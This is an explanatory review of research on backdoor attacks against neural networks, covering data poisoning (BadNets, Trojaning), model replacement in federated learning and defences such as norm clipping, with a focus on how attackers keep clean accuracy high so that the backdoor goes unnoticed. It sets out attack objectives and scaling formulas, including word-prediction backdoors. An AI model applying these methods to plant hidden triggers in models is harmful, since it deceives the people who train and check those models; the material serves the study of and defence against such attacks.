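# Backdoor attacks that optimize to preserve main-task accuracy

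## Backdoors, poisoned training data and the measurement of clean accuracy (2017–2018)

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a network may classify traffic signs correctly but read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when there is a yellow sticky note on it. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models, mostly to learn how an attacker might do it and what a buyer would notice. A buyer who tests the model only on ordinary inputs won't notice the backdoor if it hasn't reduced the model's accuracy on them. Some attackers include preserving this accuracy in the training objective, while others don't explicitly optimize for it.

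Most of the early work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, and answers with the most probable label. A neural network computes those probabilities from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training one requires examples with known labels and a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. For a small batch of examples, gradient descent computes the change in the weights that would lower the average loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. An attacker can therefore interfere with training in two places, the examples and the loss.

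Researchers evaluate a backdoored model with two scores. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants, usually excluding inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen label, since a sound model would give that label anyway. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses both scores and sorts attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data, the training code or the finished weights. Clean accuracy drop is the loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same model without the backdoor. For example, a fall from 90.0% to 89.3% is a drop of 0.7 points. A negative drop means that the backdoored model scored higher.

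### BadNets: poisoning the training data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who cannot afford to train a network and hires a contractor to do it. The user checks the returned model's accuracy on a validation set that the contractor has never seen, and accepts the model only if it reaches some target. A malicious contractor therefore only needs to reach that target accuracy on clean data, not match an honestly trained model.

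The contractor in this scenario may change anything about the training, but Gu and colleagues mostly changed only the data. They copied a random fraction of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the attacker's label, and trained as usual on the full clean set plus the copies. They sometimes had to adjust the step size or batch size to get training to converge. No step explicitly targets clean behaviour. This is ordinary poisoning, which serves as the baseline for later attacks.

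On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored versions, one for each pair of a true digit and a false one, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 points and in some versions fell by 0.05, while the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The largest rise in clean error is small in points, but it means about a third more mistakes than the baseline error of about 0.5%. The loss of clean accuracy in points looks smallest where the model was nearly perfect to begin with.

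Their second, harder task was detecting and classifying American traffic signs. The network without a backdoor scored 90.0%. Three networks with different triggers, all trained to call a triggered stop sign a speed limit, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean images. A fourth, trained to give triggered signs a random wrong label, scored 86.4%. Accuracy fell by less than one point with the yellow square, but by 2.9 points with the image of a bomb and 3.6 with the random labels, although Gu and colleagues describe the drop as below one percent. They give one accuracy figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the difference between triggers may be due to chance.

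Accuracy also fell unevenly across classes of sign, which the averages don't show. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on stop signs and warning signs hardly changed. Speed limit was the label the attacker had assigned to the trigger. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs also fell in the other two networks, by 5.4 and 3.6 points. A user who checked only average accuracy against a target would accept a model that had become markedly worse at one kind of sign.

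One further experiment did nothing to protect clean behaviour. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who retrained the last layers of the American network on clean Swedish signs, a common way of reusing a model for a related task. The backdoor survived. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of a network without the backdoor, and 61.6% on triggered ones. They then went back to the American network and strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the incoming weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger. With a factor of 100, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%, as the attacker wanted, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%.

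### Retraining a finished model without its data

An attacker who downloads a published model usually has its weights but none of its training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a backdoor attack for this case. The attack computes a trigger from the model itself, so that the trigger strongly activates a few chosen neurons. It then generates substitute training data. For each label, it starts from a bland input, which for faces is an average of many photographs, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model assigns that label with high confidence. The resulting faces seldom look like the person they represent, but they work in training much as real images would.

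Each manufactured input then entered the retraining set twice, once plain with its own label and once with the trigger and the attacker's label. The triggered copies strengthen the connection from the chosen neurons to the attacker's label. This alone would push ordinary inputs towards the same label, and the plain copies counteract it by reducing the other weights that lead there. Liu and colleagues added no special term to the loss, but half of their retraining data served only to preserve the model's existing behaviour.

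The reported drop in clean accuracy averages 2.35 points. In a fifth application, a simulated self-driving car, the steering error on the normal road did not change.

| Source | Model and backdoor | Clean accuracy before | Clean cost (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Digits, each relabelled as the next digit | 99.5% | −0.02 | 99.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 0.7 | 90.3% |
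| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs, bomb | 90.0% | 2.9 | 94.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs, flower | 90.0% | −0.2 | 93.7% |
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs, random wrong label | 90.0% | 3.6 | 98.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Face recognition | 78.0% | 2.6 | 95.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Speech recognition | 99.0% | 3.0 | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Age recognition | 55.8% | 0.2 | 100% |
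| Liu and colleagues | Attitude of a sentence | 79.0% | 3.5 | 90.8% |

An earlier attempt by the same group gives some idea of how much the plain copies helped. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the face model only on public photographs that carried the trigger, using a technique meant to preserve a model's existing behavior. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and the backdoor worked on just 36% of triggered images from the original data. The comparison is loose because the two attempts also differ in other ways.

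Two other results from the same work show that the measured drop in clean accuracy can mislead. With one recipe and one face model, the drop ranged from zero to 22.8 points depending on the design of the trigger, a far wider range than most differences between methods. When Liu and colleagues added the public test data to the retraining set, their backdoored models scored higher on that data than the originals, by 2.7 points for one well-known image network. They attributed this to overfitting, which is why clean accuracy is meaningful only on data that the attacker did not train on.

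### The clean term inside ordinary poisoning

Neither attack has an explicit instruction to preserve clean accuracy, yet both mostly do. The reason is in the arithmetic of the loss. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, define a poisoned dataset as a mixture: each example is a backdoor example with probability p and a clean one with probability 1 − p. Training minimizes the average loss over the examples, and the average over a mixture is the weighted sum of the averages over its parts:

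poisoned loss = (1 − p) × clean loss + p × backdoor loss

The clean loss carries most of the weight in this sum, so ordinary poisoning contains an implicit clean term, whose strength the attacker sets by choosing p, the poisoned share of the data. A small change that raises the clean loss by one unit reduces the total loss only if it cuts the backdoor loss by more than (1 − p)/p units. That ratio is 19 to 1 when 5% of the data are poisoned, 9 to 1 at 10%, 4 to 1 at 20%, and 1 to 1 in the training set of Liu and colleagues, which is half poisoned. Gu and colleagues add the poisoned copies to the full clean set, so ten copies per hundred images make a share of 10/110, or about 9%. The ratio applies to losses, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the top label is correct, so the clean loss can rise a good deal before any label flips.

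When the network can learn the clean task and the backdoor side by side, both losses can fall almost as low as they would separately, and p hardly affects clean accuracy. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this for linear models. If the poisoned example points in a direction in which the clean data have no extent, the poisoned model is identical to the clean one on clean inputs. The paper also summarises an earlier proof that a backdoor requires spare capacity, meaning that the model can memorize more than its ordinary task requires. The two tasks always conflict when the trigger already occurs in ordinary inputs, such as a certain colour of car, because they then require different labels for the same picture. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov,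 2020) points out that the model can be good at both only if such inputs are rare.

Experiments roughly fit this picture. Gu and colleagues found on the digits that a larger poisoned share raised the clean error and lowered the backdoor error, as the formula suggests. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of the training images for three simple classifiers, using digits and small pictures of clothing. The attack success rate was always between 96.7% and 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.15 points on the digits. The largest drop on the clothing was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier at 20%, while a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost 0.1 points at the same share. They used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so half a point is ten images and the small differences are unreliable.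 The only clear loss was in a simple model at the highest share, where one would expect the two tasks to conflict.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) shows clean accuracy staying near 90% on three datasets as the poisoned share of the training data rises from 0.5% to 10%. On one of them, a hate-speech dataset, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 60% over the same range. However, the attack leaves the labels of the poisoned sentences correct, which by design removes most of the conflict between the backdoor and the main task, so these results are weak evidence about mislabelled data.

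Because the clean loss contains no triggered inputs, further training on clean data alone does not directly push the model to change how it responds to the trigger, though it may gradually remove the backdoor incidentally as the weights shift. The same would hold for a conditional behaviour that nobody planted.

### What a more deliberate attacker can add

An attacker who controls both the data and the training procedure can choose the weights on the backdoor and clean losses, in addition to p, the poisoned share of the data. In *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write the general objective as the backdoor loss plus λ times the clean loss, where λ is any positive number, and treat the attacks of 2017 and 2018 as cases of it. Ordinary poisoning corresponds to λ = (1 − p)/p. An attacker who can choose λ freely can show the model as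 many triggered examples as needed without letting them outweigh the clean ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that no fixed pair of weights is best for conflicting tasks, and recompute the weights during training.

The attacker can also start from an unpoisoned model and add a penalty to the objective for the distance between the new weights and the old ones. The idea is that a model that has barely changed should behave as before, even on inputs the attacker did not think to include. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses a related penalty to make the attacker's model look ordinary to an inspector rather than to preserve accuracy.

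The attacker can also penalize differences between the new model's outputs and the original's on clean inputs. This is stricter than the clean loss. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they make mistakes on different ones, even though their clean accuracy is the same. The penalty counts those disagreements, so it preserves the original's errors as well as its correct answers. It also works without labels, which helps when the attacker has no reliable labels for the inputs.

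Put together, the objective has four parts:

total = a × clean loss + b × backdoor loss + c × distance moved + d × change in clean outputs

Ordinary poisoning sets a = 1 − p and b = p and leaves c and d at zero. The two usual scores, attack success rate and the drop in clean accuracy, are not enough to show how much clean accuracy each of the other settings preserves, or under which conditions. Pang and colleagues object that a single pair of these scores does not show how well an attack can trade one for the other. An attack that gives up a little success may seem better at preserving clean accuracy than it is, so a fair comparison needs the same model, the same data and about the same attack success rate for both attacks. If the aim is to match the clean model, an addition to the objective can recover at most the clean accuracy that ordinary poisoning loses, which in the experiments of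 Gu and colleagues was never more than 3.6 points and sometimes nothing.

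## Replacing the shared model in federated learning (2018)

Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each produced a finished model, so its clean accuracy depended only on how they had trained it. Federated learning takes that control away. Many participants train one shared model, each on its own data, and a central server combines what they send. An attacker who controls one participant among a hundred, or among eighty thousand, supplies a sliver of each training step, and ordinary poisoning then has almost no effect on the shared model. In 2018 two groups found ways round this, and they protected the main task differently. (The main task is the federated-learning term for what the model is meant to do, and main-task accuracy is the same thing as clean accuracy.)

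### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data on people's phones, such as typed messages and photographs. The data are private and often large, so they stay on the phone, and the server receives only changes to the model. In each round of training, the server sends the current shared model to a random group of participants. Each participant runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data for a few passes and returns the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more data, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

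Two neural networks can do the same job with very different weights, and averaging those weights may produce a network that does it badly. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit classifiers, training each network in a pair on its own 600 images. The averaged network was a poor classifier when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this common starting point, since every participant in a round starts from the same shared model.

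One person's phone is rarely representative of everyone's, so the individual results vary a lot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that participants' models tend to overfit their few examples, drift away from the shared model and score poorly on their own, and that the averaging balances this out. They write the server's rule as

G' = G + (η/n) Σ (L − G)

Here G is the current shared model, G' is the next one, and L is the model a participant returns. The sum runs over the m participants chosen for the round, n is the total number of participants, and the server sets η to control how far the shared model moves. If η equals n/m, the new model is the plain average of the returned ones. A smaller η moves the shared model only part of the way towards that average. In the image experiments, n was 100, m was 10 and η was 1, so the shared model moved a tenth of the way towards the average in each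 round, and each participant's change had a weight of one hundredth.

### How averaging dilutes a poisoned update

In the simplest attack, one participant trains on poisoned data and returns the resulting model like everyone else. Suppose one weight in the shared model is 2.00 and the backdoor requires 2.03. The attacker trains the weight to 2.03 and submits it. The server multiplies the change of 0.03 by 1/100, so the shared weight becomes only 2.0003.

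The small change that remains doesn't last either. The other participants have no backdoor examples, so nothing in their loss keeps the weight at 2.0003 rather than 2.00, and their next updates can easily erase the difference. The attacker can push the weight again only in rounds when the server chooses the attacker. If the server chooses ten of 100 participants each round, that is one round in ten on average. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' larger experiment, where the server chose 100 of 83,293 participants, it is about one round in 833. They report that the shared model quickly lost a backdoor introduced this way, and that the poisoning was very slow even when the server chose the attacker often.

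In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) found the same under conditions much more favorable to the attacker. Only ten participants, one of them malicious, trained a model to classify small pictures of clothing, and all ten took part in every round. Each participant ordinarily had 6,000 training images, and the researchers added up to 1,000 mislabelled copies of one picture to the malicious participant's data. The shared model still did not adopt the wrong label.

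Dilution also explains why this baseline loses almost no clean accuracy. Ordinary poisoning by a few participants hardly changes the shared model, so it fails to implant the backdoor and does little harm to the main task. A fair comparison would have to give the poisoner enough participants to match the success rate of model replacement.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues get round the dilution by cancelling it in advance. Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to receive. The attacker puts X in the place of G' in the server's rule and separates its own submission, S, from the other participants' models:

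X = G + (η/n) (S − G) + (η/n) Σ others (L − G)

Solving for S gives

S = G + (n/η) (X − G) − Σ others (L − G)

The attacker can't compute the last term, because the others are training at the same moment. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that it becomes small as the shared model converges, meaning that further rounds change it little. By then each honest update mostly reflects quirks of one participant's data, and the quirks of different participants largely cancel. Without that term the submission is

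S ≈ G + (n/η) (X − G)

So the attacker trains the model it wants, takes the difference from the shared model, multiplies that difference by n/η, and submits the shared model plus the result. In the example, n/η is 100 and the wanted change is still 0.03, so the attacker submits 2.00 + 100 × 0.03 = 5.00, and the server computes 2.00 + (5.00 − 2.00)/100 = 2.03. The submission need not be a usable model, because the server sends out only the averaged result.

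The accuracy of the approximation depends on the other nine participants' updates. If each of them raises the same weight by 0.01, the result is 2.0309, which is very close. If each raises it by 0.1, as might happen early in training when everyone is still learning the same basic patterns, the result is 2.039, and the error is nearly a third of the change the attacker wanted. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) restates the derivation with the same condition, that the model has sufficiently converged, and allows for participants with unequal amounts of data. With η at 1, an attacker who holds 1% of the examples in a round needs a scaling factor of 100.

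Model replacement gets the backdoor into the shared model but does nothing to preserve main-task accuracy. If the replacement is exact, every participant receives X, and the loss in main-task accuracy is whatever X lost compared with G. The multiplication adds no further loss, because the averaging undoes it. The attacker therefore has to train a model that does two things, as Gu and Liu and their colleagues did. The attacker has the advantage of starting from a model that is already good at the main task, but has only one participant's data with which to keep it good.

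### What protects the main task

The full method in the paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains X with the objective

L_model = α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano

and then multiplies the change as above. L_class is the ordinary classification loss. L_ano is a penalty for looking unlike an ordinary participant's update, for example a distance between weight matrices, and α sets the balance between them.

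The attacker computes L_class on batches that contain both backdoor and clean examples, so this one part of the formula covers both the backdoor and the main task. The mix of examples in each batch protects clean accuracy. In the image experiments, each batch of 64 held 20 backdoor images and 44 clean ones. The clean loss therefore outweighed the backdoor loss by only 2.2 to 1, compared with about 10 to 1 in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. From this ratio alone, one would expect a larger drop in clean accuracy.

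The attacker also protects main-task accuracy by starting from the shared model, which already performs the main task, and taking small steps. Honest participants made two passes over their data with a learning rate of 0.1. The attacker made up to six passes, starting at 0.05 and dividing the rate by ten after every second pass, and stopped early once the backdoor loss was low enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose the low rate mainly so that the backdoor would survive later rounds, but it should also help preserve main-task accuracy. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier task, but it didn't improve their results.

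For word prediction, the attack dropped the clean part of the loss. A language model normally incurs a loss at every word of a text, because it has to predict each one from the words before it. The attacker instead added the trigger sentence to the end of ordinary passages, which provided varied context, and computed the loss only at the last word, the one it wanted the model to predict. Clean accuracy therefore depended on changing the weights very little, and the attacker used a learning rate of 2, against 20 for honest participants. The model's structure probably helped as well. About 94% of its weights are word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one word, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that a participant changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data.

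### Results on photographs and Reddit posts

The image task used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided its 50,000 training images unequally among 100 participants. The model was a version of ResNet18, a common image classifier, with 2.7 million weights. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify certain cars as birds. The triggers were features already present in some of the photographs: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) or a wall with vertical stripes in the background (12). The researchers kept three images per feature for testing and gave the rest to the attacker.

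In the single-shot experiment, the server chose the attacker in only one round, with five rounds before the attack and 95 after it. The shared model's accuracy on the backdoor rose at once to almost 100%, then declined gradually, faster for some triggers than others. Ordinary poisoning in the same single round failed to introduce the backdoor. The researchers state that accuracy on the main task was not affected, but give no figure.

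That is plausible because the triggers were so rare. Thirty green cars are 0.06% of the training images. If green cars were equally common among the test images and the model got every one wrong, clean accuracy would fall by 0.06 points. A larger loss would have to come from other errors, such as classifying ordinary cars as birds. Overall accuracy can hide such errors, as the uneven losses across traffic signs showed, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues give no accuracy for clean cars or clean birds. They rely on the high overall accuracy because they consider false positives poorly defined for this kind of backdoor, since "bird" is the correct answer for many images. They also measured attack success on few distinct photographs, since the 1,000 test images per feature were rotated and cropped versions of the three held-out ones.

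The word-prediction task used Reddit posts. The participants were 83,293 users with 150 to 500 posts each, and the server chose 100 of them per round. The model had 10 million weights and a dictionary of 50,000 words. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a particular word, such as a brand name. With η at 800, n/η was again about 100. A single submission in one round again raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, with no reported effect on the main task.

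The only figure for the loss in main-task accuracy comes from a harder version of this test, in which the attacker planted ten sentences with one submission. Immediately afterwards, the shared model reached at least 90% on each sentence, and its main-task accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. Accuracy in next-word prediction is low even without an attack, at 19.3% in these experiments. If "less than 1%" means percentage points, the model may have lost up to about one in twenty of its correct predictions. If it means a share of the model's accuracy, the loss is under 0.2 points. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the drop negligible because accuracy fluctuates from round to round. That fluctuation also means the experiment could not have detected a much smaller loss.

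The main task failed in one experiment. For comparison with Gu and colleagues, the paper also tested a pixel pattern, a small mark that the attacker adds to any picture to make the model answer "bird". Only 5 images in each batch of 64 carried the mark, so clean examples outnumbered marked ones by almost 12 to 1, a far higher ratio than in the car experiments. The model still overfitted and called most images birds unless the attacker trained with 20,000 clean images, which is two fifths of the whole training set and more than a single compromised participant would normally hold. For the car features, the attacker had needed 640, the same number as every other participant. The pixel pattern probably demands more of the network because it can appear on any picture, so the network must also learn not to answer "bird" for the same pictures without the mark. Weighting the clean loss heavily did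 not help when the attacker had too few clean images.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured how many participants an attacker must control if those participants are chosen only now and then over 100 rounds. For images, model replacement with 1% of participants gave the same backdoor accuracy as data poisoning with 20%. For words, the paper gives inconsistent figures for data poisoning. According to the introduction, with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones are enough for model replacement to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needs 400, or 0.5%. The results section gives the same share for model replacement, 0.01%, but 2.5% for data poisoning, which would be 2,000 participants. Data poisoning therefore needs either 50 or 250 times as many participants to get the backdoor into the shared model. Neither comparison covers clean accuracy at equal attack success.

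### Naming the clean loss separately

Bhagoji and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. Their attacker tries to make the shared model classify one existing image of a sandal as a sneaker. This aim is narrower than that of a usual backdoor, whose trigger is a feature that many inputs could share. A few experiments use ten chosen inputs instead of one. The data are spread evenly, so every participant has a similar mixture.

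Their first attack has no clean term. The malicious participant trains only on the chosen picture with the wrong label and multiplies its update by ten, the number of participants. The nine honest participants supply all the training on the main task. On the clothing pictures, the shared model was highly confident in the wrong answer after three rounds and still converged to good overall accuracy. However, the accuracy of the attacker's own submission never came within 10% of the shared model's.

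The second version adds two terms, and the objective becomes

λ × loss on the chosen inputs with wrong labels + loss on the attacker's own clean data + ρ × distance from the others' average update

The last term uses the honest participants' average update from the previous round because the attacker doesn't yet know the current one. The clean loss is now a separate term, with a weight that doesn't depend on how many examples of each kind are in a batch. It was meant to make the attacker's submission score like an honest participant's, so it protects the submitted model directly and the shared model indirectly. With λ at 10, the submission came within 10% of the shared model's accuracy in 10 of 15 rounds.

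A third version, which Bhagoji and colleagues call alternating minimization, alternates between the goals instead of adding them up. The attacker first takes a step that lowers the loss on the chosen inputs and multiplies only that step by λ. The attacker then trains the resulting weights on the other two terms, which repairs some of the damage, and repeats the cycle. Bhagoji and colleagues ran ten repair steps for every step towards the wrong label because they had found that more repair gave better results. The submission's accuracy then stayed close to the shared model's.

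The repair had a price in how quickly the attack took hold. Without it, the shared model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.63 after two rounds, 0.93 after three and 0.99 after four. With alternating minimization it was 0.17, 0.34 and 0.88. (Elsewhere in the same paper they describe the alternating attack as highly confident from the second round on, which does not fit these numbers.)

The clearest figures for clean accuracy come from their second dataset, in which a small network predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without an attack it scored 84.8%. The attack with no clean term brought the shared model down to about 80%, and alternating minimization kept it at 84%. Repairing the main task therefore saved about four points out of nearly five. This is the nearest thing to a matched comparison in either group's work, and it has several weaknesses:

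- Alternating minimization left the model about 0.7 confident in the wrong answer, while the plain attack reached high confidence, so some of the saving may reflect a weaker attack.
- The repair steps normally include the distance term too, so the clean loss can't take all the credit.
- They stopped training when the shared model reached 84% on this dataset. The figure for the alternating attack is also the stopping point, and the remaining gap of 0.8 points may not be a cost of the attack at all.
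- They report one randomly chosen example, with no spread over repeated runs.

The comparison also doesn't cover ordinary poisoning, which always includes some clean data, while the plain attack trains on none. The four points come from an attacker who ignores the main task entirely and multiplies the result by ten. If anything, they are an upper bound on how much more main-task accuracy a separate clean term preserves than mixing in clean examples does.

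With ten chosen inputs instead of one, the plain attack also hurt the shared model's accuracy on the clothing pictures, and alternating minimization countered this. With 100 participants instead of ten, the malicious one had far fewer clean examples, and Bhagoji and colleagues found that this limited how much the repair steps could improve its submission. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same limit with the pixel pattern. The objective in both cases included preserving the main task, but a handful of examples represents that task poorly. Sun and colleagues assume that their attacker has clean examples from the true distribution, but note that such data may be harder to obtain in practice.

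### The dispute between the two groups

Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiply the whole update, while Bhagoji and colleagues multiply only the part that serves the attack. The effect of this choice depends on what the honest participants are doing. Suppose there are ten participants whose updates count equally, so the factor is ten. Training on the main task would lower one of the model's weights by 0.001, and training on the backdoor would raise it by 0.004. The attacker wants the net change, a rise of 0.003.

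| What the nine honest participants do | Multiply the whole update | Multiply only the backdoor part |
|---|---|---|
| Their changes cancel out | +0.0030 | +0.0039 |
| Each lowers the weight by 0.001 | +0.0021 | +0.0030 |

In the first row, the shared model has nearly converged. Multiplying the whole update gives exactly the change the attacker wants, but if only the backdoor part is multiplied, averaging removes nine tenths of the correction for the main task. In the second row, everyone is still learning the main task, so the honest participants supply the missing correction, and multiplying only the backdoor part gives the right result. Real updates interact in more complicated ways, but the arithmetic fits the stage of training each group had in mind. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mostly attacked a model near convergence, and Bhagoji and colleagues attacked from the first rounds.

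Their published criticisms of each other mostly follow from this difference. Bhagoji and colleagues write that model replacement is ineffective when the model has not converged, and that multiplying a whole poisoned update harms the shared model's performance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues partly agree. They say their method works in any round but better near convergence, and in their tests, backdoors from very early rounds tend to vanish quickly because the honest updates at that stage are large and overwrite them.

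Bagdasaryan and colleagues object in turn that multiplying the backdoor part amounts to raising the learning rate on the backdoor examples, when the attacker ought to lower it. They argue that the shared model then loses the backdoor quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round to maintain it. The experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues partly support this. The malicious participant took part in every round in their main set-up, but not in the runs with 100 participants. In those runs, the wrong answer disappeared in some rounds with only honest participants, although it was present at the end of training.

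Bagdasaryan and colleagues also object that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack changes the label of one picture instead of a whole kind of input, which is fair for most of the experiments. They say the attack does not converge on large networks, but they give no figures. Bhagoji and colleagues tested only two small networks, so their results don't show whether this is true.

The groups also disagree about who came first. Bagdasaryan and colleagues posted their paper in July 2018, and Bhagoji and colleagues posted theirs in November. In a later version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the other group's attack as a modification of their own algorithm, published several months after an early draft of their paper had become public. Bhagoji and colleagues describe the earlier paper as "concurrent and independent" work.

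Neither group reports running the other's attack on its own task, so there is no direct comparison of how much each method reduces clean accuracy. Both groups set the balance between the two goals by hand, one through the mixture in each batch and the other through λ and the number of repair steps. In 2020, attackers began to use the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which recomputes that balance during training.

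## Later tests of federated backdoors: accuracy, durability and clipping (2019–2026)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported almost no loss of clean accuracy in 2018, but under conditions that favored the attacker. The attacker held nearly all the examples of the targeted kind, and in the main experiments the server averaged whatever updates it received. In 2019, Sun and colleagues changed both conditions.

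The experiments used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest participants could hold similar 7s with correct labels, so their training worked against the backdoor. The server chose 30 participants per round. The researchers tested attackers controlling 3.3% of participants, or about one in every round, and 0.33%, or about one every ten rounds. They concluded that success depends largely on the share of malicious participants and falls off below 1%. The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, since the model had to learn more exceptions with the same number of weights.

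### Norm clipping and its price

Model replacement works by sending a very large update, so a server can resist it by limiting the size of updates. The norm of an update is its overall length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. In norm clipping, the server sets a limit M and shrinks any longer update to length M without changing its direction:

clipped update = update / max(1, norm/M)

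In Sun and colleagues' set-up, averaging divides each update by about 30, so when the limit M on update length is 3, one attacker can move the shared model by a length of at most 0.1 per round. This limit has little effect on honest participants, because in most rounds about 90% of their updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop it, but adding a little random noise to the weights weakened the backdoor further without hurting overall performance much. The researchers show clean accuracy only as curves, so they give no exact figure for the small effect on the main task.

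Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared ways of combining updates on CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. Main-task accuracy was 86.6% with both plain averaging and norm clipping, 84.2% with the median of each weight, and 46.9% with Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others. Clipping therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test, while some more elaborate defences reduced it far more than most backdoors do.

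In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found on CIFAR-10 that adding enough noise to defend against their backdoor also lowered overall accuracy, and lowered accuracy on unusual photographs of aeroplanes even more. Krum had a similar bias in their tests, and never selected an honest participant who held such photographs.

Clipping also forces the attacker to keep the backdoored model close to the shared model, which makes the distance penalty described earlier effectively compulsory. A backdoor that works under a tight limit is therefore likely to reduce main-task accuracy only slightly, because the attacker couldn't change much else in the model. Attackers have since adapted to clipping and other defences, so testing a defence against one fixed attack overstates the protection it gives.

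### Scaling too far

Multiplying an update can itself damage the main task. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), Zawad, Ali and colleagues studied how uneven data among participants affects backdoors, and in one test they multiplied the malicious models' weights by 5 and by 10. The attack success rate rose only slightly, and the shared model's accuracy fell. They show both results in a graph, without exact numbers.

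This seems to contradict the derivation of model replacement, in which averaging undoes the multiplication exactly. The number of attackers probably explains the difference. By default, half of the participants in each of their rounds were malicious. If the scaling test kept that default, averaging only halved the attackers' change, and a factor of 2 would have restored it. Factors of 5 and 10 would have produced 2.5 and 5 times the intended change. With half the participants already malicious, scaling also had little room to raise attack success. The result is good evidence that an attacker who misjudges the factor loses clean accuracy, but it provides little evidence about a single attacker who gets the factor right.

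### Why rare inputs cost little

Wang and colleagues call an input an edge case if it has a small but nonzero probability of occurring in ordinary data. One of their backdoors made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of those planes, so any loss of accuracy on the usual test set must come from errors on other inputs.

Those other errors depend on how much the weights have to change, and Wang and colleagues prove a result about this. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies a list of incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, and the attacker wants to shift its output for a targeted input without changing its output for clean ones. If clean inputs reach the layer as (1, 0) and the targeted input as (1, d), the weight on the first number can't change, since that would alter the clean output. The weight on the second number must therefore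 change by shift/d to produce the whole shift. For a shift of 1, the change is 1 if d is 1 and 10 if d is 0.1. The weights therefore have to change more for a targeted input that the network represents much like clean ones than for an unusual input.

This construction does not reduce main-task accuracy on the examples it covers. However, the proof assumes that the layer's representations of all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples, and few layers are wide enough for a dataset of tens of thousands of images. The proof explains why backdoors on unusual inputs do little harm to main-task accuracy, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy an ordinary network would lose.

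The experimental results are qualitatively consistent with this. Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors in five tasks, including classifying photographs, digits and tweets and predicting the next word, with 0.5% to 1% of participants malicious. Ordinary poisoning was enough in several tasks, although it had failed in the 2018 experiments. Giving honest participants some of the same rare inputs with correct labels weakened the backdoor in all five tasks, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of those inputs. Smaller networks were harder to backdoor but worse at the main task, so a defender who shrinks the network to remove its spare capacity would also lose clean accuracy.

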